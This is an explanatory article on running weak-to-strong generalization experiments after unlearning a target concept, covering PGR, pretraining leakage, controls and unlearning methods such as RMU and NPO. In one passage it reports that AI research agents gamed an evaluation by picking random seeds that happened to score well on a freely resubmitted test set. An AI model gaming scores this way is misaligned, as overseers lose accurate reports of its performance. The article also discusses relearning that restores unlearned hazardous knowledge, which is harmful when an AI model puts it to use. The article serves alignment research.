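# Unlearning a target concept before weak-to-strong fine-tuning

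## Weak-to-strong experiments and the problem of what the student already knows

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on answers from a less capable one, outscores the model that supplied the answers. Researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend: people may have to supervise systems that know more than they do. A known weakness of these experiments is that the capable model's original training text usually covered the task already, so a high score may reflect what the model knew beforehand. One proposed remedy is to first remove the relevant concept from the capable model by machine unlearning, then measure how well it learns the task from the weaker model's answers. No published study seems to have run that whole sequence, and most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from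 experiments that share only part of the design.

Developers usually shape a language model's behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they may not be able to do for a million lines of intricate code. This supervision problem has become less hypothetical since researchers first framed it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that machine intelligence is starting to exceed that of humans. He named generalization, or how a model carries what it learned in training into new situations, as the fundamental challenge of alignment.

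### The three training runs

A language model acquires its abilities in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, which teaches it grammar, facts and skills. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, often from a single task and labeled with the correct answers.

At OpenAI in December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the supervision problem into an experiment that needs no human supervisors at all. For each task they ran fine-tuning three times:

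1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor. It then answered a fresh set of questions, and its predictions, mistakes included, became the weak labels. A weak label can be hard (one answer) or soft (a probability for each answer).
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

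All three models then took the same test, marked against the true answers. The summary measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only a point or two, a little noise in the test scores can change PGR a lot.

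A student is trained to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors, so it is not obvious that it should ever beat its supervisor. If it reproduced the labels perfectly, its PGR would be exactly 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because they argued that a large model should already have a good internal representation of the task from pretraining, which the supervisor only has to elicit. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, made the same argument in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, but the student has a higher prior on the truth.

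### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Their results differed a good deal across the three kinds of task they tried.

GPT-4 fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language benchmarks converted to two-way classification. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak label. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), described the result as close to GPT-3.5-level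 performance.

Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the student had to give the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was narrow. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. Increasing model size in several small steps, with each student supervising the next larger model, helped on chess but hardly at all on the language benchmarks.

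Results were worst on reward modeling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and the human-feedback method uses it in place of a human rater. This task is the closest to the alignment problem that motivated the work, and Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

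They also found some of the imitation they had feared. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose early in training, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, though, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones.

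EleutherAI repeated the experiment on open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. PGR was above zero on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, every model scored above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Other loss functions, retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers, and filtering the labels with simple classifiers gave no convincing gain. EleutherAI suggested that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but warned that larger models might behave differently.

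The best results of 2026 are much higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter one as student. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set served partly as a tuning set, and some agents exploited this by picking random seeds that happened to score well. Scores on other datasets are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant gain in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with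 the company's production training system.

Another approach is to discard bad labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label was correct, then fine-tuned students only on the labels it rated most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, these students' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of students trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, and significantly better in one. The method requires correctly labeled questions from a related source.

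### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues warned that their results may be too optimistic as a forecast for superhuman models because of a problem they called pretraining leakage. The pretraining corpus consists largely of text by people who can already do the tasks in question, so the student has seen human-level performance before it is trained on any weak labels. For example, they wrote that questions much like those in SciQ, a benchmark of simple science questions, are very likely to be somewhere in the GPT-4 pretraining data, perhaps on a forum or in a slightly different form. A student fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's SciQ answers may need to learn little more than which of its existing abilities to use, which may make the ability artificially easy to elicit.

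This does not show up in PGR. The student and the ceiling model are copies of the same pretrained model, so whatever pretraining contributed raises both scores.

Results from Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest how large that contribution can be. Their supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6% on five question sets, including SciQ. The largest student, Qwen3-14B, averaged 79.4% without fine-tuning, 86.0% after fine-tuning on unfiltered weak labels, and 87.0% after fine-tuning on correct labels. By the PGR formula, the student would score about 0.78 before any fine-tuning. The supervisor was not fine-tuned either, as it would be in the original design, and fine-tuning it would have narrowed the gap. Still, the student's high starting score shows why Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured recovery from that score instead of the supervisor's. By their measure, unfiltered weak labels recovered 86.8% of the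 improvement that correct labels bring, so the weak labels also helped, though the full improvement was only 7.6 points, compared with 34.4 when measured from the supervisor's score.

Some of the new methods openly rely on the student's prior knowledge. Wen and colleagues' agents found one that depends heavily on the student's answers before training. It transferred to mathematics but failed on coding, where those answers were much weaker. The team tried to ensure that memorized pretraining data would not be enough to solve its datasets. This rules out a student reciting stored answers, but a model that has memorized none of the test items can still have learned from pretraining what a helpful reply looks like.

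Leakage may inflate some methods' results more than others. Prompting means putting instructions or a few worked examples into the model's input without changing its weights. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the largest models often did about as well when prompted with five correctly answered examples as they did after fine-tuning. They conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks that the model already predicts are likely to appear in text. They left testing this to future work. Even if they are right, we would know only that fine-tuning results are less inflated than prompting results, not how inflated either is.

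Another of their measurements fits the idea that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on correct answers. The probe reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained student, 78% on the student fine-tuned on weak labels, and 82% on a student fully fine-tuned on correct answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answer easier to recover from the student's activations.

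This matters for alignment because a superhuman ability may have no counterpart in human writing, which describes what people can do. A system might acquire such an ability through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a score, and its pretraining text would then contain no examples of it. In a small example from chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts that had been outside human knowledge from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, so people could evidently understand them. Burns and colleagues expected latent abilities of this kind to be harder to elicit, but they called this an intuition, and in one small experiment on images a student that had never seen a classification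 label still outperformed its supervisor.

### Taking the concept away first

Machine unlearning is a way to create something like this situation on purpose. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data, facts or abilities. The researcher specifies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as before. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend a strict definition, under which the result must be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. In the SciQ example, a researcher could use unlearning to remove a scientific concept from the student, fine-tune the student on a weak supervisor's answers about that concept, and see whether it still outperforms the supervisor. If it did, old knowledge of the concept could not explain the gain,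 provided the unlearning had removed that knowledge. If the unlearning had only hidden it, the weak labels might uncover it again, and the recovery would look exactly like learning.

Researchers call these two outcomes removal and suppression. Removal takes the knowledge out of the model's weights, while suppression leaves it there but makes it hard to reach, so the model no longer gives the answer when asked in the usual way. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that the two are different goals and call for different techniques. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds an intermediate level, in which the knowledge is weaker but still present. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression and describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge. Yoon and colleagues also cite work in which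 a little further fine-tuning restored information that a model had supposedly lost.

A concept is also hard to remove, even in principle. In the strict sense, removal means deleting identifiable pieces of data from the corpus and then training a new model. Bogen and colleagues observe that this cannot target a pattern the model has learned by combining many sources. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. A scientific concept has many more such connections. Researchers have to decide which of them count as part of the concept before they can say what a model without it would look like, and training that model from scratch for comparison is often too expensive for today's large models.

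## How the experiment works and what its results could mean

The full experiment adds an unlearning stage before the weak-label training that Burns and colleagues introduced. Knowledge recovered after unlearning can look just like new learning, so researchers need several additional scores to interpret the result.

### The sequence

1. Choose a concept. The strong student should handle it well before unlearning. The weak supervisor should do better than chance on it but still make plenty of mistakes, since labels at chance level would carry no information and perfect labels would leave no gap to recover.
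2. Build the forget set and the retain set, and keep the questions for the later steps out of both. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, took this precaution when they unlearned computer science algorithms. Their forget sets held questions about each algorithm, but none of the programming problems they later used as the test, because training on those could have taught the model simply to refuse them.
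3. Unlearn the concept. The usual training objective has two parts: L_unlearn = L_forget + λ · L_retain. Minimizing the first part pushes the student away from its old answers on the forget set, minimizing the second preserves its performance on the retain set, and λ sets the balance.
4. Check for residue. A low score on the concept is the minimum. The researcher should also try to bring the knowledge back, for instance by retraining a copy of the student on some of the removed facts and testing it on the others.
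5. Fine-tune the unlearned student on the weak supervisor's labels for a fresh set of questions about the concept.
6. Score the student against the true answers, on questions it has not met at any earlier step.

The check in step 4 matters because step 5 involves fine-tuning, which can undo unlearning. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to make unlearning last, describes existing methods applied after pretraining as often brittle under fine-tuning. A researcher who skips the check can conclude very little from a higher score in step 6.

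### Three outcomes

An unlearned student starts out performing well below its supervisor. After training on weak labels, it may improve to about the supervisor's level, which gives a PGR of about 0 no matter how much it improved. A student can reach that level by copying the labels, so this result shows only that it can still learn the task after unlearning.

The student may also outperform its supervisor, which is the definition of weak-to-strong generalization. This means the student correctly answers some questions that the supervisor would get wrong, which the labels alone cannot explain. Either some of the student's old knowledge survived the unlearning, or its general abilities let it find the pattern behind the noisy labels.

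A student scoring higher than it did before unlearning may be the strongest result, depending on which earlier score the researcher uses. A pretrained model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a task may score low because it hasn't been trained on the answer format, so weak labels can raise a student's score even when nothing has been unlearned, as they did in the experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues. The fairer comparison is with a copy of the original student fine-tuned on the same weak labels.

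Unlearning can change a model in ways unrelated to the target concept. Zhao and colleagues gave models step-by-step explanations of algorithms the models had unlearned. One of these algorithms inverts the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text that helps with compression. The unlearned version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded at this in 37.5% of its attempts, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Unlearning cannot have added knowledge of the algorithm, so the extra training presumably changed something else, such as how well the model used written instructions.

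### A worked example

The following scores are invented for illustration. Each is the percentage of two-choice questions a student answers correctly, so a student that guesses gets about 50.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | correct labels | 70 |
| Original student (original ceiling) | correct labels | 90 |
| Unlearned student | nothing further | 52 |
| Unlearned student | weak labels | 80 |
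| Unlearned student (its own ceiling) | correct labels | 88 |
| Never-exposed control | weak labels | 69 or 76 |

The unlearned student has gone from near chance to ten points above its supervisor. Against the original ceiling, its PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. Unlearning may have done some lasting damage, though, so there is a case for using the ceiling that the unlearned student can reach, which gives a PGR of (80 − 70) / (88 − 70), or about 0.56. The second figure is higher even though the student's answers are the same. An unlearning method that does more damage will lower the student's ceiling and can raise the second PGR without improving the score, which is a reason to report both figures.

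Neither figure shows where the ten points came from. To find out, the researcher needs a never-exposed control, which is a comparable student that did not learn the concept in pretraining and is fine-tuned on the same weak labels. One way to get such a student is to pretrain a model on text that leaves the concept out.

If the control reaches 69, a student without prior knowledge has learned from the labels roughly what the supervisor knew and nothing more. The unlearned student's extra 11 points then most likely come from knowledge that survived the unlearning, and the PGR of 0.5 mainly measures the recovery of that knowledge.

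If the control reaches 76, a student can score six points above its supervisor without prior exposure to the concept, which is the kind of weak-to-strong generalization the experiment was meant to find. If the control's ceiling is also 88, its PGR is 0.33. Retained knowledge would explain at most the remaining four points, and those may be noise. On a test of 500 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points if the models' errors are independent.

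All this assumes that the control is comparable. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes simulations on synthetic data in which a student with a poor starting point could not outperform its supervisor, while students with good starting points quickly did. So a control with worse pretraining overall might stop at 69 for reasons unrelated to the missing concept. Unlearning causes the opposite error if it also damages the student's general ability, because the student's score will then understate how much knowledge of the concept it kept.

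A second control, which needs no new pretraining, is to fine-tune another copy of the unlearned student on unrelated questions and test it on the concept. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten material when fine-tuned on harmless data that does not contain it. A model retrained without the forgotten data should not recover it this way. If the student in the example rose from 52 to 65 after training on unrelated questions, 13 points of its improvement from training on weak labels would require no information about the concept from those labels.

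Results on individual questions can also help distinguish recovery from new learning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) splits the gain in ordinary weak-to-strong training between elicitation of what the student already knows and complementary knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks. It sorts questions by whether the supervisor gets them right and whether a strong model fine-tuned on correct answers does. In the invented example, the supervisor misses 30 questions in every 100, and the student must get at least 10 of those right to reach 80. If the original student could answer nearly all the questions that the student gets right and the supervisor misses, recovery becomes a more likely explanation. But a student that has learned the concept afresh would also do well on many of them, so the never-exposed control is still needed.

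### Facts and rules

How much a recovered score can show depends heavily on whether the concept is a collection of separate facts or a rule.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) built tests from facts chosen so that someone who knew all but one of them, plus the rest of the training data, could not realistically guess the missing one. For example, someone could not work out from the dates of other events that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949. When Deeb and Roger adapted an existing benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they filtered it because some questions tested skills and others relied on the same piece of information, so training on some could have taught a model the answers to others.

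With independent facts like these, weak labels for one set of questions cannot teach the student the answers to another set. If the student's score on the second set rises well above chance, it must have kept the knowledge. Independent facts are therefore very good for detecting retention, but useless for showing that a student can learn a new concept from a weak supervisor. A student that had lost the facts would stay at chance on the held-out questions however good the labels were. If the labels and the test covered the same facts, the student could learn the supervisor's answers but could not correct the supervisor's mistakes.

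A rule behaves differently because examples of it carry over to new cases. A model that has seen enough correct products can learn to multiply numbers it has never seen together. Information theory gives an exact way of stating the contrast. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measured how much a model learns from its training labels that also helps it to predict new ones:

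EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum is the total code length for the n training labels when each is encoded using the model's prediction just before it trains on that label. The second term is the code length for n new labels under the finished model. The difference is the excess description length (EDL). If the labels are random, with k equally likely values, both terms are about n log k and EDL is about zero, even if the model memorizes every training label, because memorizing them doesn't help it predict new ones. Independent facts are much like random labels for a student that has lost them.

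In another toy model from Donoway and colleagues, the learner has to decide which of m possible rules is correct, and a single example can rule out all but one. With 1,024 rules, a yes-or-no answer that fits only one of them removes 10 bits of uncertainty. They use this to explain why a little fine-tuning can have such a large effect on a pretrained model. If the model already has several relevant abilities, a few examples may be enough to show which one the task requires. Weak labels are less reliable here because a mistaken label on an informative example points to the wrong rule.

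Recovering an ability that a model already has can take very little training. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in one example can often unlock a large part of the model's maximum performance in such cases. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap. However, fast improvement doesn't show that a model is recovering an ability unless researchers know how fast a model without it would learn it, an objection Deeb and Roger make to tests based on relearning time. The starting score can't distinguish recovery from learning either because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, models with and without a latent ability can perform identically before fine-tuning.

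The results in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) show why the experiment needs a control model that was never exposed to the target concept. The researchers trained one small model on all four arithmetic operations and another, which they called the oracle, on addition and subtraction only. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle's outputs until the two matched almost perfectly. Judging by its outputs alone, the first model seemed never to have learned multiplication or division. But when they fine-tuned both models on those operations, the first model learned them much faster than the oracle did. This was not a weak-to-strong experiment, because the training examples were correct. Still, without the oracle for comparison, an observer would have had no reason to suspect that the first model was recovering an old skill rather than learning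 a new one.

Even with such a control, fast relearning might not show that the model had retained the information. In a comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger's post about his research with Deeb, a reader imagined a perfect scalpel that cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so that a small amount of Harry Potter text would restore the knowledge. The model would then relearn faster than a never-exposed one, although the information was gone. Roger replied that it depends on how one makes the hole. If someone had replaced every fact with its opposite, for example, an attacker could recover the originals by reversing the model's answers. For someone worried about misuse, a hole that is so easy to fill is nearly as bad as retained knowledge. It is also a problem in a weak-to-strong experiment,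 because the student would learn quickly as a result of the shape left by pretraining.

Facts and rules are not always easy to separate. Roger argued that most skills depend on knowledge that researchers could unlearn much as they would a fact. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions requires certain patterns that the language models of 2024 could not work out from scratch. A researcher could therefore test a skill in two parts, detecting retention with its separate facts and measuring learning with the part that generalizes.

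### Two readings of recovery

Suppose the controls show that most of the student's gain was recovery. Whether this ruins the experiment depends on its purpose.

If the experiment is meant to simulate a concept the student has never observed, recovery of the unlearned concept is a confound. The researcher unlearned the concept to remove leakage from pretraining, and any knowledge the student recovers still comes from pretraining.

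If the purpose is instead to study elicitation, recovery may be exactly the quantity of interest. Burns and colleagues wanted the weak supervisor only to elicit what the strong model already knows. A student with a suppressed concept is convenient for testing this, because the researcher knows that the student had the knowledge, has a record of how well the student used it, and can measure how much of it the weak labels bring back.

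Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the idea of eliciting hidden knowledge earlier, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, which people use to search for actions with good outcomes. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looked fine while something terrible happened. The model might "know" about the tampering, but its supervisors would see only the picture. The supervisors want the model to report a fact they cannot observe themselves.

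Suppressed knowledge may be a poor substitute for this, because the student still learned it from human text. In pretraining, the student saw the concept's name, definitions and worked examples, and connected its internal representation of the concept to them. Unlearning may have weakened those connections and changed little else, in which case the weak labels only have to restore them. In the camera case, the supervisor's labels would have to pick out something inside the model that may never have had a name.

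In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues blocked four models from producing the words in an algorithm's name, without changing the models' weights. The models' success rate on problems that called for the algorithm fell by 23.2 percentage points on average. Recall of a well-documented algorithm evidently depends in part on the name people gave it, and an ability that a model had acquired by trial and error would have no such name.

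If a student recovers suppressed knowledge, the result supports the fairly narrow claim that weak labels can restore access to something the model once learned from people. The image experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closer to the second purpose. It used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The students had no labels to remember, although people had devised the categories and could easily check them.

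A failure to recover the knowledge might suggest that knowledge with no human counterpart would be even harder to elicit. But the failure could also come from the unlearning itself, which can scramble a model's internal representations and may hide knowledge in a way that has no equivalent in an ordinary superhuman model.

### How much to remove

For either purpose, the researcher has to decide where the concept ends. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025), a position paper without experiments, contains the most explicit proposal. Yang wanted to know whether language models can generate scientific knowledge or only recombine what they have memorized. An ablation removes part of a system to see what difference it makes. Here, the researcher would remove a known result from a model, give the model basic axioms and tools, and see whether it could derive the result again.

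Removing the result alone would not be enough, so Yang defined a forget-closure, written F(T) for a target result T. It contains:

- direct statements of T, including proofs and code
- paraphrases of those statements
- lemmas and other building blocks that entail T
- chains of inference that lead to T indirectly
- other formulations that give the same answers

One of Yang's two suggested pilots uses the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a short string of characters inside a longer one. The obvious method lines the short string up with each position in the longer one and starts comparing again after every mismatch. KMP first finds which parts of the short string repeat its beginning, so after a mismatch it can continue without going back over the longer string. The number of steps KMP takes grows with the sum of the two lengths, while for the obvious method it can grow with their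 product.

The researcher would unlearn KMP along with related explanations, code templates and paraphrases. Yang would then have the researcher check for leaks by asking paraphrased and indirect questions, searching the model's activations for traces of KMP, and trying to recover it with prompts or a little fine-tuning. Next, the model would have to write an efficient string-matching program, which would pass or fail on hidden tests of its answers and running time. A test on unrelated subjects would show whether unlearning had damaged the model's general ability.

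The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Yang suggests that the model might derive KMP by reasoning about prefix functions. A prefix function records how the short string repeats its own beginning, which is the main idea of KMP. By Yang's definition it belongs in the forget-closure, and a model that could still reason about it would already have most of what it needs to derive KMP. But if the researcher removed every chain of inference that led to KMP, the model would be certain to fail. The test works only if some of these chains remain, but the definition does not specify which ones.

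*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) made the same idea precise for simple facts. Let K be the set of facts a model knows, R a set of logical rules, and Ω(K, R) the deductive closure, which is K plus everything that follows from it under R. A method that removes a set of facts U has deeply unlearned the target fact k only if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R). For example, the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross follows from two others, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. To deeply unlearn the first fact, a method must also remove at least one of the other two.

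Either one would do, so there is no single correct set to remove. Wu and colleagues tested this with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, each just large enough to block every deduction of the target. Removing a single fact could require removing more than ten. They tried four unlearning methods on four models, and none could on average remove 80% of such a set while keeping 80% of the remaining facts; the best kept 77%. The models had learned these facts in a recent round of fine-tuning, which may make them easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining.

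*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes deeply unlearning a fact as a problem of working backward, in which researchers have to trace the fact to the premises that support it and decide which ones to cut. When researchers edit a fact, they instead work forward to update its consequences.

Scientific concepts have no tidy list of rules like this, and many of their premises also support other concepts. *UnUnlearning* (2024) gives a simplified example in which a tiger is a big, striped cat. A model could lose the concept of a tiger and keep "big" and "striped," which it also needs for zebras. If it lost those too, it would get worse at permitted subjects.

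Pieces of this kind are useful in a weak-to-strong experiment because a student that has lost "tiger" but kept "cat," "big" and "striped" still has the means to learn the concept from labeled examples. It needs the labels because it can't deduce from what it has kept which combination people call a tiger. The researcher can therefore leave the pieces in place and remove only what would identify the concept without the labels. This is much harder with something like KMP, where a capable student might derive the method from the retained pieces before it saw any labels.

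Zhao and colleagues turned Yang's proposal into an experiment on 20 algorithms, including KMP. They tried to suppress direct recall of each algorithm in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. This is a much narrower target than the algorithm's full forget-closure. Afterward, a judging model found nothing about the target algorithm in 90% to 96% of answers to probe questions, depending on which unlearned model was tested. Each unlearned model then made 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help, with access to Python and to a copy of itself that commented on its failures.

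None of the three models recovered KMP without hints, and 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. The algorithms the models recovered tended to be simple. A general hint about the approach raised success on KMP to 15.6% for one model and 3.1% for another, and a step-by-step explanation raised it to between 31% and 86%. Like weak labels, hints give the model outside information, but these hints were correct and much more detailed than a label.

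Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to reinvent an algorithm, because any leftover knowledge could only help. Such knowledge may have helped with Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. Of the 20 algorithms, it had the lowest forgetting rate in all three models, and one model recovered it in 88.3% of attempts. But unlearning can also lower the recovery rate by damaging the model. Gemma-4-12B scored 82.2% on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest before unlearning, 53.3% after unlearning the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs, and 45.6% after unlearning the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform. It recovered neither algorithm without hints, but it might have failed only because it had lost so much general ability. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's results are better evidence about reinvention, because it also recovered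 neither algorithm but lost less than three points on the same contest and six or seven on a coding benchmark.

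## How unlearning methods change the student

The damage to Gemma-4-12B shows that it can be hard to unlearn one subject without harming others. The most common methods make the old answers less likely, scramble the model's internal activations, or train the model to give different answers. None of them acts directly on the stored knowledge, so much of it can remain in the weights.

### Three common methods

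Gradient difference runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. Training normally lowers a loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. Deeb and Roger write the reversed objective as:

Loss = −L_forget + α · L_retain

This is the general unlearning objective with a negated training loss as its first part. The retain coefficient α replaces λ, and a smaller α means stronger unlearning.

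L_forget has no upper limit, so the first term can keep pushing long after the model has stopped giving the old answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces it with a term that levels off. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write it as:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−β · log(π(x) / π₀(x)))]

Here π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the current and original models give to a text x, E is the average over the forget set, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how soon the loss flattens. Once π(x) is far below π₀(x), the loss is close to zero and training stops pushing π(x) lower.

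Neither loss specifies how the text should become less probable. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris." A model can make "Paris" less likely here by losing the fact, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that an answer follows "is." In the last two cases, the link between France and Paris may survive. Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates for different sentences in a small Llama model and estimated that unlearning this sentence also unlearns that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. By the same estimate, the effect on the original fact about Paris was weaker in other languages, at 54% in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

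Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The researcher picks one layer of the model and trains with two goals. On forget text, the layer's activations should move toward a fixed random vector. On retain text, they should stay where they were in the original model:

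L_RMU = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

In this formula, h and h₀ are the layer's activations in the current and original models, x_f and x_r are forget and retain texts, u is the random direction, and c sets its length. The first version steered along a more meaningful direction, found by subtracting the activations for the prompt "You are an expert at [subject]" from those for "You are a novice at [subject]". *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the random version that later work uses.

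RMU usually updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. In a Llama model with 32 layers, the other 29 do not change, so they keep whatever they contribute to the concept. However, text about the concept now reaches the layers after the chosen one as noise.

The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. For each multiple-choice question, Deeb and Roger wrote one plain sentence for every wrong option, such as one giving 1949 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, and trained the model on these sentences in the usual way. This lowered accuracy less than gradient difference or RMU did. The training rewards the model for producing new answers, which it can do without losing the old one.

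Training a model to refuse is similar. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced JensUn++, which trains the model to say it cannot verify the information, even when it is already partway through the correct answer. After unlearning four topics in turn, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model revealed only 3% of the target facts in response to any question in the standard tests, and it produced no gibberish. Refusal suits a chatbot better than a weak-to-strong student, because weak labels would train the student to answer questions about the concept and so might train the refusal away.

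### Writing a forget set for a whole subject

A forget set for one fact can be a few sentences, but a whole subject needs text that covers most of what the model knows about it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, automated this with GPT-4o-mini, starting from just the name of the subject:

1. The model lists 10 subdomains.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. This gives 800 bullet points.
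3. It writes five short textbook chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in all. The researchers then split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

For Harry Potter, one of the subjects tested, the textbook was a better forget set than excerpts from the novels. With RMU on Llama 3 8B, the excerpts reduced accuracy on Harry Potter questions from 75.6% to 36.8%, but they also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.3% to 20.6%. The textbook reduced Harry Potter accuracy further, to 26.2%, and GSM8K accuracy only to 73.3%. The excerpts likely hurt GSM8K accuracy more because novels are mostly ordinary English prose, which the model needs for everything else.

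Zhu and colleagues also removed steps from the process to see which mattered. They scored each forget set as half the percentage drop in accuracy on the target subject minus half the average percentage drop on general tests. When GPT-4o-mini wrote Harry Potter chapters directly, without subdomains, audiences or bullet points, its text became more repetitive and the average score fell from 28.1 to 21.7. The biosecurity score fell from 17.8 to 14.2, but the cybersecurity score barely changed. More varied text therefore seems to help with some subjects but make little difference to others.

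Sondej and Yang, who had a list of separate facts to remove, took almost the opposite approach. They used three short sentences per fact and found that adding more made unlearning worse, perhaps because the first few sentences were better. Cutting unnecessary words greatly reduced the damage to other knowledge. These results are compatible if variety helps to cover a subject while padding only adds ordinary language for the model to unlearn.

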